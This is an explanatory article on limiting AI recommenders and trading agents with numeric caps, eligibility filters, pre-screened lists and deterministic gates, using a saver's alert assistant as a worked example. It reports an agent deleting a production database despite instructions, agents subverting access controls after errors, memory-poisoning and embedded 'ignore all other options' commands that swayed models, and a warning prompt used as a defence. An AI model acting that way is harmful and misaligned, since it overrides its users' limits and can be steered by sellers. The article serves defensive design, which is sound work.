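# Replacing vague instructions to AI recommenders with caps, eligibility filters and pre-screened option sets

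## What an AI recommender does and what can limit it

An AI recommender picks or ranks options for a person or another program to act on. The idea is older than today's AI. AI Engineer's *Recommendation Systems* begins its history with GroupLens, which in 1994 predicted how readers would rate articles on the Usenet discussion network. Language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, now let people instruct such systems with a sentence of plain English. In September 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents built on these models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) quotes the company's description of a feature that lets an agent run overnight and "look for opportunities while you sleep".

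A vague instruction leaves many decisions to the agent. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, warned in its 2026 supervisory report that agents could go beyond what a user intended, and it recommended that brokers add safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

Ordinary code can check some safeguards without AI. A *cap* is a numerical ceiling on one proposal, on a running total or on a rate, such as orders per day. "No more than a modest sum" is not a cap because it contains no number. An *eligibility filter* is a yes-or-no test that an option must pass before the recommender may propose it. An *allow-list* names the permitted options and excludes everything else. An allow-list is a *pre-screened set* if someone examined and approved each option before the recommender received the list.

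### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a saver with $200,000 sets up an AI assistant to watch 5,000 securities (shares, bonds and funds that trade on a market) with the single instruction "alert on opportunities". Each alert names a security, suggests an amount to buy and gives a paragraph of reasons. The saver then decides whether to buy. This case is fictional, but Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes a similar one, in which an investor, Colin Edsman, has an agent named Alex regularly scan the market for promising stocks and funds.

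The assistant starts by gathering options. Its *option set* is everything it could propose, and that set is unbounded when nobody has listed or limited it. The 5,000 securities the assistant watches don't limit the set, because the instruction doesn't forbid an alert about another security or a suggestion to put the whole $200,000 into one company's stock.

Carefully comparing thousands of items takes computing time, so many recommenders narrow the options first. *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) describes a film recommender with 6,924 titles. One program turns each film's description into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar films near each other. It averages the vectors of the films a user liked, does the same for the films the user disliked, and uses both averages to select a pool of candidates.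 A second program reorders the pool and outputs the top ten. The experiments also include a version with no candidate list, in which the language model generates titles itself. That version has no list to filter beforehand, so only a check on the output can keep an unwanted title from reaching the user.

An eligibility filter normally takes effect at this gathering step, before any scoring. A pre-screened set takes effect earlier, since somebody fixed the options before the request arrived. Either is easy to confuse with the shortlist, which saves computation by limiting how many items the ranking model scores but doesn't forbid any. AI Engineer gives an example with four items, A to D. D is excluded because it is unavailable. C is available, but the shortlist has room for only two items, so the ranking model never scores it. Both are missing from the results, but C may well make the shortlist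 for the next request.

The ranker then scores each remaining option and sorts by score. What the score measures depends on the target someone chose. In another of AI Engineer's examples, shoppers click on garment A with probability 0.30 and on garment B with probability 0.20, but the chance that they buy and keep the garment is 0.04 for A and 0.07 for B. A ranker that targets clicks therefore puts A first, while one that targets kept purchases puts B first. The saver's instruction fails partly because "opportunity" doesn't specify a target. Caps and filters don't affect this calculation. In the same guide's words, "Eligibility is Boolean; preference is comparative", so a high score can't make an unavailable item permissible.

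The assistant then turns the top entry into a proposal, with a security and an amount. A cap on the size of a purchase can first apply here, because no amount existed earlier. A cap on a running total or a rate also needs a record of earlier proposals. Filters can run a second time at this stage. According to the documentation site Mintlify, the published feed algorithm of the social network X runs one set of filters before scoring and another after selection. For the saver, a second pass would catch a security that had stopped trading since the first, or one that the language model named from outside the shortlist.

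After making a choice, the model writes a paragraph explaining it. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that language models can also explain earlier on why an item should enter the candidate set. The paragraph is poor evidence of how the model made its choice. *FIRE* (2025) shows explanations generated from Tripadvisor, Amazon and Yelp data that read fluently but offer vague sentiment or generic praise instead of the model's actual grounds. Even an accurate explanation can cite attributes that the user doesn't care about, a failure that *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) calls preference inconsistency. Some explanations are faithful, but the earlier studies that *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) reviews found that faithfulness varies between models and settings, so someone reading a single alert can't tell whether its explanation is faithful. A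 cap should therefore be checked against the amount in the order itself, not the text around it.

In the last step, the saver or a program acts on the recommendation. If the saver acts, the recommender's explanation has probably already influenced the decision. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites research finding that explanations can persuade people to accept a recommendation even when the explanations aren't factual. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. If a program acts, there may be no human review. Robinhood warns customers in its *Agentic Trading overview* that an agent told to proceed without approval can place trades without their confirmation. A limit's last chance to stop a purchase comes between the finished proposal and the purchase itself, which is where caps mostly apply.

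### Loose rules, testable clauses, checks and gates

A *loose rule* is an instruction that nobody can show was broken from recorded facts. If an assistant is told to "alert on opportunities", no record will show that something it sent wasn't an opportunity, and a later fall in price shows only that it turned out badly. A rule can be lax without being loose. "Never suggest spending more than $190,000 at once" is nearly worthless as protection, but anyone can tell whether the assistant broke it by looking at the suggested amount.

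A *testable clause* specifies a recorded fact, a comparison, a threshold and what happens on failure. One of Robinhood's sample instructions, to buy $100 of ROAR (a placeholder ticker) every time its price falls 2% or more in one day, has the first three. The fact is the day's price change, the comparison is "at least", and the threshold is 2%. Adding "otherwise place no order" would complete the clause. Another sample instruction, to rebalance a portfolio to 20% ROAR and 80% of a second stock, isn't testable because it gives no tolerance to separate drift from a breach. Prices move as soon as the agent finishes, so ROAR's share drifts to, say, 20.1%.

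A *deterministic check* is code that returns the same verdict for the same inputs and calls no model, such as code that compares the amount of an order with a stored figure. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes Conseca, a system for securing general-purpose agents. Conseca's enforcement code is deterministic, but the system does not meet this definition because a language model writes a policy for each context. The same order could therefore pass under one generated policy and fail under another.

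A *gate* is the program that applies deterministic checks between the recommender's proposal and its effect. A payment card with a spending limit is a familiar one. Robinhood (2026) offers a virtual card for agents, on which the customer sets a limit that only the customer controls. The agent may try to buy what it likes, but the charge still has to clear the limit. The tool list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* contains something that resembles a gate: one tool simulates an order and returns pre-trade warnings, and a separate tool places the order. Robinhood mentions no requirement that an order pass the simulation before the agent can place it. If the agent can skip the check, the check is not a gate, however good the warnings are. (Where in the software a gate has to sit so that nothing can go round it is a separate engineering problem.)

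### How exact a rule is and how firmly it holds

A rule can be precise without being enforced, though people often treat the two as the same. In a September 2026 paper, Baracaldo, a security researcher at IBM, separates them by placing each rule on two axes: definition, from fuzzy to strict, and enforceability, from soft to hard. Hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees, while soft ones depend on a machine-learning model and may not work on a given occasion. She also considers where in the software enforcement happens. She judges only the general region where each rule falls, and doesn't claim to measure the rules or rank them strictly.

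The four rules below are classified by her definitions. She classifies the sycophancy rule herself, and the other classifications apply her definitions to Robinhood's examples and to the saver's assistant.

| Rule | Definition | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A spending limit set on the agent's virtual card | Exact | Hard: the limit sits outside the agent |
| "No more than $30", written in the agent's instructions | Exact | Soft: the model has to comply |
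| "Prevent sycophancy" (a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with its user) | Fuzzy | Soft: no deterministic mechanism exists |
| "Alert on opportunities" | Fuzzy | Soft: the model interprets it |

Robinhood suggests that a pet owner ask the agent for a durable, five-star dog toy costing no more than $30. That limit is as exact as a card limit, but if the card allows $200, the $30 limit holds only if the model follows the instruction. Baracaldo calls it "Pretty Please" enforcement when a rule is written in a prompt and the system relies on the model to follow it. Her main example is an agent from the coding service Replit that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to make no changes. The established remedy for that is ordinary access control, which withholds permission to delete.

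She cites two further findings on how far a prompt can be trusted. *Agent Meltdowns* exposed agents to simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file, and 64.7% of the runs that met an error led to dangerous actions, including subverting access controls. Every one of those runs had a planted error, so the figure does not estimate how often a $30 limit fails, but it does show that agents can take dangerous actions without an attacker. FragFuse, an attack that hides a forbidden instruction in pieces in an agent's long-term memory, got past four agents with access rules in their prompts and three systems that use language models to guard agents.

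The sentence in the prompt can still help. Baracaldo accepts describing the desired behavior to a model as guidance, and an agent that has the $30 figure will presumably waste less time on $45 toys. She objects to relying on the sentence where code could do the job. Code can't prevent sycophancy, so she accepts soft enforcement there as the best available. Tools such as Mellea offer a middle option by splitting a long instruction into small requirements, checking the model's work against each one and having it redone if necessary.

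"Alert on opportunities" is fuzzy, like the sycophancy rule, but it is easier to make exact. Much of what the saver cares about (how much money, how often, which kinds of security) is already recorded as facts, so those parts can be written as exact rules and then enforced by a gate. The exact rules will cover less than the fuzzy instruction they replace, as one of Baracaldo's pairs shows. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy and needs a trained model, whereas code can apply a list of forbidden words with certainty but will pass a hateful sentence made of ordinary words. She recommends using both in some cases.

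### A permitted purchase can still be a bad one

For the saver, that narrower question is whether the assistant may propose this purchase. No cap or filter can settle whether the purchase is wise. If a cap limits a purchase to $500 and the security becomes worthless, the saver loses $500 instead of $200,000. This protection would be the same if the assistant had picked the security at random.

Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises a separate account for the AI agent and trade approvals that are on by default. The page does not guarantee the "accuracy, completeness, or suitability" of anything the agent produces, and it warns that customers may lose their entire investment. The separate account keeps the agent's trades away from the rest of a customer's money, but the agent can still lose everything in that account.

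Of the available limits, a pre-screened set comes closest to improving the choice itself, because a person has examined each item. The quality of the set depends on that person's judgment at the time, and the recommender can still pick the worst item at the worst moment. Good results don't prove that the limits improved the choice. Hindustan Times reports on Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old whose agent scores options trades, checks the best one against a list of criteria and then buys. He says his account grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. The gain is self-reported, comes from one account over a short period and includes a single trade that returned more than 500%, so it can't show how much was due to the criteria, the scoring or luck.

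## Why "alert on opportunities" rules out almost nothing

The saver can find out in about an hour how much the instruction excludes. They can draw ten options at random from everything the assistant could propose and try to write an acceptable case for each, with a language model's help if that is quicker. A case is acceptable if nobody can point to a word in the instruction that the proposal breaks. The result is how many of the ten options the instruction forbids, whatever case anyone writes for them.

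Whoever writes the cases should try to get the options accepted, and the cases don't have to be good. An option looking like a terrible idea isn't a reason to reject the case for it, because nothing in the instruction makes the assistant agree.

Suppose the ten securities drawn from the saver's 5,000 include a large bank, a government bond fund, a shipping company whose shares have halved in price and a drug developer with no revenue. The shipping company could count as an opportunity because its shares are cheap after their fall. If they had doubled, they could count because of their momentum, and if they hadn't moved, because the market had overlooked them. The drug developer could be years ahead of its rivals, and the bond fund offers shelter if shares fall. It is just as easy to make a case for the bank and the other six, so the instruction rules out none of the ten.

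If a rule forbids none of ten random options, that doesn't prove the rule is empty, because a rule that forbade 26% of all options would give the same result about one time in twenty. In the saver's case, the better evidence is that the same few arguments fit any price history. By contrast, the saver's finished rules permit only 60 of the 5,000 securities, so a random ten will contain no permitted security 89% of the time. But forbidding most of the ten doesn't prove that a rule is good, since "only securities whose names begin with Q" would also forbid nearly all of them.

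### What the top score is worth

In practice the assistant scores the securities and sends an alert about the best one, rather than drawing at random. The ranking could therefore rule out options that the instruction allows, but how well it does so depends on how wrong the scores are and whether they are equally wrong for every option.

A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a small example. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but large random errors have shifted their labels, the highest of which is 60. Someone who takes the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

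Smith and Winkler (2006), two decision analysts at Duke University, appear to have named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the option with the highest estimate will usually turn out worse than estimated, because choosing the highest estimate favors options that happened to be overestimated.

A simple model shows how large the effect is. Suppose a security's score is its true value plus an error, where the true value is its yearly return minus the average security's, in percentage points. True values and errors are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of *t* and *s* respectively. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²).

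The highest of *n* scores will then average m·√(t² + s²), where *m* is the average highest value among *n* draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is about 2.3 for 60 draws and 3.7 for 5,000. On average only a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of any score is true value, and the rest is error. Multiplying the top score by that fraction gives the expected true value of the top pick:

m·t²/√(t² + s²)

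The remaining m·s²/√(t² + s²) is the average disappointment. Both quantities grow with *m*, so a larger set gives a better pick but also a larger disappointment. With t = 1 and s = 1, the best-scoring of 60 securities has an average score of 3.3 points and an average true value of 1.6. For the best-scoring of 5,000, these averages rise to 5.2 and 2.6.

So if the errors are equally large for all options, the curse gives the saver no reason to shorten the list. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is that the naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, not that the optimizer decides badly. The optimism can still do harm, because a saver who expects 5.2 points will probably buy more than one who expects 2.6.

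The disappointment also depends on how close the options are in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the original paper, give figures from a simulation with three options. If all three are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 times, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it is only 0.07 times, and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a programming error.

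### When a shorter list gives a better pick

Errors are rarely the same size. Suppose 60 of the saver's 5,000 securities are funds with long records and detailed accounts, so their scores have an error of 0.5. The other 4,940 are obscure, so their scores have an error of 3. True values have the same spread, t = 1, in both groups.

| Set | Error (s) | Average top score | Average true value of that pick |
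| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 securities, equal errors | 1 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 securities, equal errors | 1 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 60 well-documented funds | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4,940 obscure securities | 3 | 11.6 | 1.2 |

The assistant compares scores, so it will nearly always choose the obscure security with the score of 11.6 points. The saver gets 1.2 on average and would have got 2.1 from the best-scoring documented fund. About a thousand obscure securities outscore that fund. Some of them are better than the fund, since roughly 90 of the 4,940 have true values above 2.1, but the scores are too noisy to show which ones.

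This result depends on the numbers. If the error for obscure securities were below about 1.5, the full set would give the better pick after all. The assumption that true values vary equally in both groups also favors the short list. A fund holds many shares whose gains and losses partly cancel, so funds probably differ less from one another than single companies do. If *t* is 0.5 for the funds and stays at 1 for everything else, the best-scoring fund is worth only 0.8, and the restriction makes the average pick worse. The saver may have other good reasons to prefer funds, such as smaller losses in a bad year. But "a shorter list gives better picks" is true only under conditions that someone has to check. (How long the list should be is a further choice.)

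### Could the assistant discount its own scores?

Under Smith and Winkler's remedy, which doesn't need a list, the assistant would treat each score as uncertain evidence, combine it with its prior estimate using Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence), and rank the results. In the model above, that means multiplying each score by t²/(t² + s²), which is 0.8 for documented funds and 0.1 for obscure securities. The obscure security's score falls from 11.6 to 1.2 and the fund's from 2.6 to 2.1, so the fund ranks higher.

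This is a serious objection to filtering. An assistant that discounts correctly will on average do at least as well as one restricted to the 60 funds, because it can still pick an obscure security when the evidence for it is overwhelming. A filter throws that chance away. (With these particular numbers the chance is worth very little, as the discounted winner is nearly always a documented fund.)

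To shrink the scores correctly, the assistant needs the average true value, the spread of true values in each group and the size of the error in each score. Modest mistakes in these numbers are enough to undo the benefit. Suppose it underestimates the error for obscure securities by a third, using 2 instead of 3. It then multiplies their scores by 0.2, the top one shrinks only to 2.3, and the obscure security ranks above the fund again.

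The error in each score is hard to estimate. Scoring the same security twenty times shows how much a language model's answers vary, but it doesn't reveal an error that all twenty scores share, such as inflation from a misleading press release. Comparing old scores with later results would be better evidence, but such records are likely to be thinnest for obscure securities. An error that inflates every score equally doesn't change the ranking, but one that inflates only the scores of obscure securities moves them up. To draw up a pre-screened list, someone only has to judge which options have far more reliable scores than the rest. That judgment is cruder and can also be wrong, but it doesn't require an error estimate for each of 5,000 securities.

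Shrinking high scores may also be too mild a correction. In the model, a higher score within one group always means a higher expected value. *A normative theory of luck* describes Denrell and Liu's 2012 model, in which this does not hold. Exceptional success there tends to occur where early luck makes later success more likely, so the most successful can be less able than those just below them. If part of the stock market works like this, an assistant that scores securities on past gains should sometimes reverse its ranking at the very top, which a uniform discount never does.

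### Arguments for wrong answers

The saver sees a paragraph of reasons, not the error in a score. One might hope that a bad pick would come with obviously bad reasons.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how far model-written arguments move people on common-sense questions, where readers should need little help. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote two arguments about each answer, one that it was plausible and one that it was implausible. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument for the right answer, the bedroom, was that a bedroom is private. Its argument against was that people in many households share one.

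GPT-4o therefore did what the ten-option test requires for each of 200 answers, arguing both for and against it. People rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for, the argument against or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, which gave 3,000 ratings, and the researchers compared these with ratings from an earlier study that showed people no arguments. Seventeen language models rated the same material. In the table, figures for social questions come before the slash and those for general knowledge come after it.

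| Change in average rating | Wrong answer, argument for | Right answer, argument for | Right answer, argument against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | +0.47 / +0.45 | −0.26 / −0.44 | −1.39 / −1.08 |
| OpenAI models | +0.88 / +1.03 | +0.26 / +0.25 | −1.70 / −1.74 |
| Other models | +0.82 / +0.92 | +0.42 / +0.31 | −1.09 / −1.21 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised people's ratings by almost half a point, but an argument for a right answer lowered them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes readers wonder whether it is obvious. On general knowledge questions, the fall almost exactly cancels the rise for wrong answers. On social questions, it offsets a little over half of the rise, and the overall shift in ratings for those questions was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069).

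A favorable argument alone wasn't enough to put wrong answers ahead of right ones. But on the social questions, the choice of what to argue for reversed the order: wrong answers with an argument in their favor averaged 2.81, while right answers with an argument against them averaged 2.72. On general knowledge, people still put the right answers ahead, 3.28 to 2.86. The language models reversed the order on both kinds of question.

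An alert normally contains only the case for buying. Adding the case against would help somewhat, since people who read both arguments barely changed their ratings of wrong answers (+0.05 and −0.17). But they also became less sure of right answers, whose ratings fell by 0.75 and 0.65. Having a second language model review the alert looks even worse, because favorable arguments for wrong answers moved the models about twice as far as they moved people.

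The experiment used everyday questions, American raters and arguments from a single model that is now old, and it didn't test investments. Palta and colleagues suspect that the risk is greater on technical subjects, where readers can rely less on their own knowledge. That is plausible, and a saver reading about an unfamiliar drug developer is in roughly that position.

### What moves the choice

Reasons could still be useful if they revealed what caused the choice, but research on whether they do is mixed, as the earlier discussion of faithfulness showed. Running the same choice twice with one detail changed is a way to find a cause without trusting the explanation.

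Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, built a benchmark called BiasRecBench on this principle. It has 200 queries each for choosing research papers, products and job candidates. Each query comes with five options, one of them slightly better than the rest. The best product meets every requirement in the shopper's query, while the others miss one. The best candidate meets all three of a job's criteria, and the others meet two. The best paper was accepted with a reviewers' score above 7, and the others were borderline rejections with scores of 5 to 6.

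The researchers recorded how often a model picked the best option, then added a claim to one of the weaker options and had the model choose again. Some claims invoked authority, such as a link to Google DeepMind for a paper or a chief executive's recommendation for a candidate, and others invoked popularity, such as a "#1 Best Seller" badge. None of the claims changed the option's merits. The table shows the percentage of correct picks before and after, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

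| Domain and added claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers, authority | 92.5 → 60.0 | 95.0 → 57.0 | 94.0 → 84.0 | 85.0 → 68.0 |
| Papers, popularity | 92.5 → 67.0 | 90.0 → 78.0 | 94.0 → 86.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 |
| Products, authority | 86.5 → 76.5 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 84.0 |
| Products, popularity | 86.5 → 62.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 89.5 → 71.0 |
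| Candidates, authority | 64.5 → 44.0 | 83.5 → 41.5 | 82.0 → 73.5 | 80.0 → 74.5 |

Accuracy fell in all twenty cases. The largest drop was Gemini 3 Pro's on job candidates, where one false recommendation cut accuracy by half. Small differences deserve little weight, because accuracy varied even before any claim was added. Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 72% to 94% across all the shopping tests. The paper also contains an error, giving Gemini 3 Pro's loss from popular products as 24.5 points although its two accuracies differ by 28.5. These problems are too small to explain the losses of 30 or 40 points.

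Some persuasion tactics didn't work on the models. A paper's claim to be unprecedented gained it almost nothing, and pressure to decide quickly on a candidate slightly improved accuracy. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found similarly mixed responses in shopping agents when it assigned labels to products at random. The agents penalized advertisements but trusted the platform's own endorsements.

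A product that has sold 100,000 units probably is better than average, so a buyer who can't inspect it would be right to take the sales into account. But the claims in BiasRecBench were false, and the models could not check them. Anyone who writes a product page or a stock newsletter can add such a claim. For the saver's assistant, the error in a score is then no longer just bad luck, because people with something to sell can increase it on purpose.

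One case in the paper shows how little an honest explanation helps. Asked for a stainless steel pan for deep frying, DeepSeek-R1 first chose the best pan and cited its three-layer construction. When the researchers added "Amazon's Choice" and "Best Seller" badges to a weaker pan, the model switched to that one. Its reasoning openly mentioned the badges alongside features that suit deep frying, so a reader would have found nothing suspicious without comparing the two runs to see that the badges changed the choice. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often models mention such badges in their reasoning.

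### Close options, newer models and a warning in the prompt

Accuracy depends heavily on the margin between options. Tang and colleagues repeated the hiring test on GPT-4o with weaker candidates who met only one of three criteria. In the earlier test, where the margin was narrow, a claim of authority had cut accuracy from 85% to 73.5%, and an embedded command to pick the candidate had cut it to 61.5%. With the wider margin, accuracy stayed at 98% or more whatever they added. This was one model in one domain, but the result fits Smith and Winkler's simulation, where errors mattered less as the gap between options widened.

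Having thousands of options makes a ranker's task harder, because the best of them will be close in value. In the bell-curve model, the best and second-best true values among 5,000 options are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart on average, compared with nearly 0.4 among 60. The five options in each BiasRecBench query may resemble the saver's shortlist, which no longer contains the obviously bad securities and where small advantages decide the order.

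Position in the list may matter for the same reason. It had little effect in BiasRecBench, where one option really was better, but *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* calls rank order a first-order driver of its agents' choices. In the same study, adding 0.1 to the rating of a product with a 10% chance of selection raised that chance to 22.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 25.7% for GPT-4.1. In the more than 80,000 trials of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher rating made a product 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to be chosen by 14 of 17 models. The increase for GPT-4o Mini was only about 20 points, but that was still more than four times the increase for humans.

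All these models are old by the standards of October 2026, so the figures shouldn't be read as error rates for assistants now on sale. The two Gemini models give some idea of what changes between generations. An embedded command such as "ignore all other options" cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on products from 86.5% to 40.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 92.5% to 97% on products and by 27 points on candidates, possibly because the model counted the command against the option that contained it. Although the newer model resisted this obvious manipulation better, claims of authority, such as a respectable-looking reference, reduced its accuracy more than the older model's on both papers and candidates.

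Extra reasoning shows much the same pattern. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, with a version trained to reason at length before answering. When shopping tasks contained embedded commands, the reasoning version got 45% right and the ordinary one got 8.5%. With a false claim of popularity, both got 66.5%.

One easy defense is to warn the model. Tang and colleagues added a prompt that told GPT-4o to check claims of authority, ignore popularity and brand names, and treat embedded instructions as information. With this prompt, the loss from authority claims about papers fell from 10 points to 3.5, and the loss from popular products from 19.5 to 8.5. The 20.5-point loss from commands in candidates' profiles disappeared. The saver's assistant should have a similar warning, since it takes only a paragraph of text.

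However, the warning named the same tricks that the test then used, and the researchers report its effect only for GPT-4o. Authority claims had reduced that model's accuracy on papers and candidates far less than either Gemini model's. The warning is also still a request to the model, which is soft enforcement in Baracaldo's sense. Training helped less consistently. Fifty worked examples raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on candidates from 68% to 76% when a rival had a claim of authority, but left it at 82% when a rival had a famous employer or university. Tang and colleagues note that a malicious developer could use the same kind of training to make a model prefer particular brands.

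## Rewriting the instruction as clauses that code can test

"Alert on opportunities" is shorthand for preferences the saver has never written down. A rewrite starts with the saver's reactions to past alerts, because they are the best record of those preferences.

Suppose the assistant has sent 40 alerts in eight weeks. The saver rereads them and marks each one wanted or unwanted, based on whether they would have been glad to get it that day, given what they knew then. Marking alerts by what the price did afterward would mostly measure luck. Say the saver marks 11 as wanted and 29 as unwanted, and briefly notes the objection to each unwanted one. Fourteen were about companies the saver had no way to assess, nine suggested too much money, four came late in a week that had already brought several alerts, and two just seemed like bad ideas.

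The saver now looks for a recorded fact behind each objection. The objection about money is easy to test using the amount of the proposed order, because every wanted alert was for $4,000 or less and the nine expensive ones were for $6,000 or more. Any threshold between $4,000 and $6,000 would fit the past alerts equally well.

The saver first tries to exclude the 14 companies by size, since most were small. But two were large, and one of the wanted alerts was about a small fund. Security type works better, because all 11 wanted alerts were about funds and all 14 unwanted ones were about single companies. A clause that admits every fund would still let in hundreds the saver has never looked at, so the saver lists 60 permitted funds, which is a stricter rule than the past alerts require.

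The four late alerts differ from the wanted ones only in how many alerts arrived in the seven days before each one. The saver can count these earlier alerts from the dates in their inbox, but a program needs its own log of the alerts it has sent.

The saver should not search for a clause to catch the two bad ideas that remain. With enough fields to choose from, one will separate those two alerts from the other 11 by accident. A meaningless number, such as the minute at which an alert arrived, has a 1 in 39 chance of doing so at some threshold, so a record with 40 such numbers will probably contain one that does. The saver should use a fact in a clause only if they can explain why it matters.

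### The instruction before and after

A clause is testable when it specifies a fact, a comparison, a threshold and an action on failure. The table lists these along with the source of each fact, so that the program reads the amount from the order rather than from the assistant's reasons.

| Before: "alert on opportunities" | Fact | Source | Test | On failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any amount | Amount of this purchase | Proposed order | At most $4,000 | Discard the alert |
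| No limit on the total | Earlier purchases from alerts plus this one | Brokerage records and proposed order | At most $20,000 | Discard the alert and tell the saver that the money has run out |
| Any number of alerts | Alerts sent in the previous seven days | Log of sent alerts | Fewer than two | Discard the alert |
| Any security | The security's identifier | Proposed order | On the list of 60 funds | Discard the alert and log the name |
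| Whatever the assistant considers an opportunity | None | None | None | The assistant ranks and the saver decides |

The wording also has to cover missing data. A person would read "Block any order above $4,000" and "Pass an order only if its amount is at most $4,000" as the same rule, but a program applies them differently when the amount is blank. The first lets the order through because a blank isn't above $4,000, while the second stops it.

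The word "opportunity" can stay in the assistant's prompt as guidance, since the gate never reads it.

### What to leave to judgment

Handshake, a recruiting platform, asks employers to do a similar rewrite when they list criteria for a job. An AI system then highlights the applicants who best meet those criteria. Handshake accepts at most ten per job, each no longer than 100 characters. It rejects subjective or vague criteria, such as "Great attitude" or "Must be a culture fit", and also the single word "Experienced". One of its model criteria, "1+ years of experience in customer support", contains a fact, a comparison and a threshold.

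Some of the suggested replacements are weaker. "Excellent written communication skills" is still a matter of opinion. To avoid discrimination, the guide replaces "Looking for recent grads only" with "Must have graduated by May 2025", which someone who graduated in 1985 would pass. That's a sensible change for an employer who must not filter by age, but it shows that more exact wording can change who qualifies. Handshake's criteria also aren't an eligibility filter, because they only affect the order of applicants and a model decides who meets them.

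A deterministic check can only compare things that somebody has recorded. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) makes this point about policy engines, programs that apply written rules to structured data. An engine can check whether a model is on an allow-list or whether a human review took place, because both are fields in a record, but not whether a code change matched a requirement written in prose.

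As the human review example suggests, a clause can rely on judgment if a person judges, the system records the verdict, and the code checks that the verdict exists. The saver's list of 60 funds works this way. It replaces "a fund I understand", which code can't test, with "a fund on the list I approved in March", which it can.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about when exact wording is worth the trouble. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a *rule*, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a *standard*. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing. Whoever writes a rule decides what it requires before anyone acts, while a court decides afterward what a standard required. A rule therefore takes more effort to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, while a standard takes more effort to apply, because drivers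 and courts have to work it out for each case.

So the choice depends on the number of cases. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, and let *c* be the average cost of handling one case, mistakes included. The rule is cheaper once the number of cases *n* satisfies

n > F / (c_standard − c_rule)

Suppose the four clauses take the saver four hours longer to write than a one-line instruction, and checking whether an alert is acceptable at all takes five minutes. If code does this check without error and without using any of the saver's time, the clauses make up the extra four hours after 48 alerts, or about ten weeks at the old rate of five a week. If the clauses wrongly discard one alert in twenty, and each lost alert sets the saver back the equivalent of 20 minutes, the saving per alert falls to four minutes and the break-even point rises to 60 alerts, and with enough mistakes the clauses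 never break even.

Those mistakes happen near the limit. A $4,100 purchase of an excellent fund fails the test and a $3,900 purchase of a mediocre one passes. Rules don't have to be this crude. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a command is from when somebody supplies the detail. A rule with twenty exceptions can draw as fine a line as a judge would. The saver could allow $6,000 for government bond funds and $2,000 for funds that invest in a single industry. Each refinement takes time to write and needs another recorded fact, and few savers will want twenty.

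A clause is worth leaving loose when it will rarely matter, or when it covers situations too varied to list. For example, the saver might want no alert about a fund "if recent news makes its record a poor guide to its future". The manager may have left, the fund may have changed what it invests in, or a regulator may be investigating it. A list of such events would never be complete, and most weeks none of them will happen.

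But legal standards have courts to apply them. Someone has to apply the saver's clause too, or it is just advice to the assistant. The saver can do it by checking the news before buying, though this takes some time per alert and they will already have read the assistant's argument. A second model can do it on every alert, which is soft enforcement in Baracaldo's terms.

### Letting a model write the clauses

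Four clauses are easy to write by hand, but a company with a rulebook of many pages may be tempted to have a language model translate it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, October 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, describes a compiler that does this in four passes. A compiler is a program that translates text into a form that a machine can execute. This one produces rules for a gate, which checks each *tool call*, an agent's request to run an operation such as canceling a reservation.

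- PARSE splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from. It uses no AI.
- EXTRACT is the only pass with a language model. For each clause, the model picks a condition from a fixed vocabulary and names the tools that the condition should block. It can only express "block when this holds". The pass runs five times, because the model's answers vary.
- RESOLVE checks each candidate rule against the list of tools and the fields that each tool accepts. It repairs or rejects faulty candidates, and a majority vote over the five runs removes the unstable ones.
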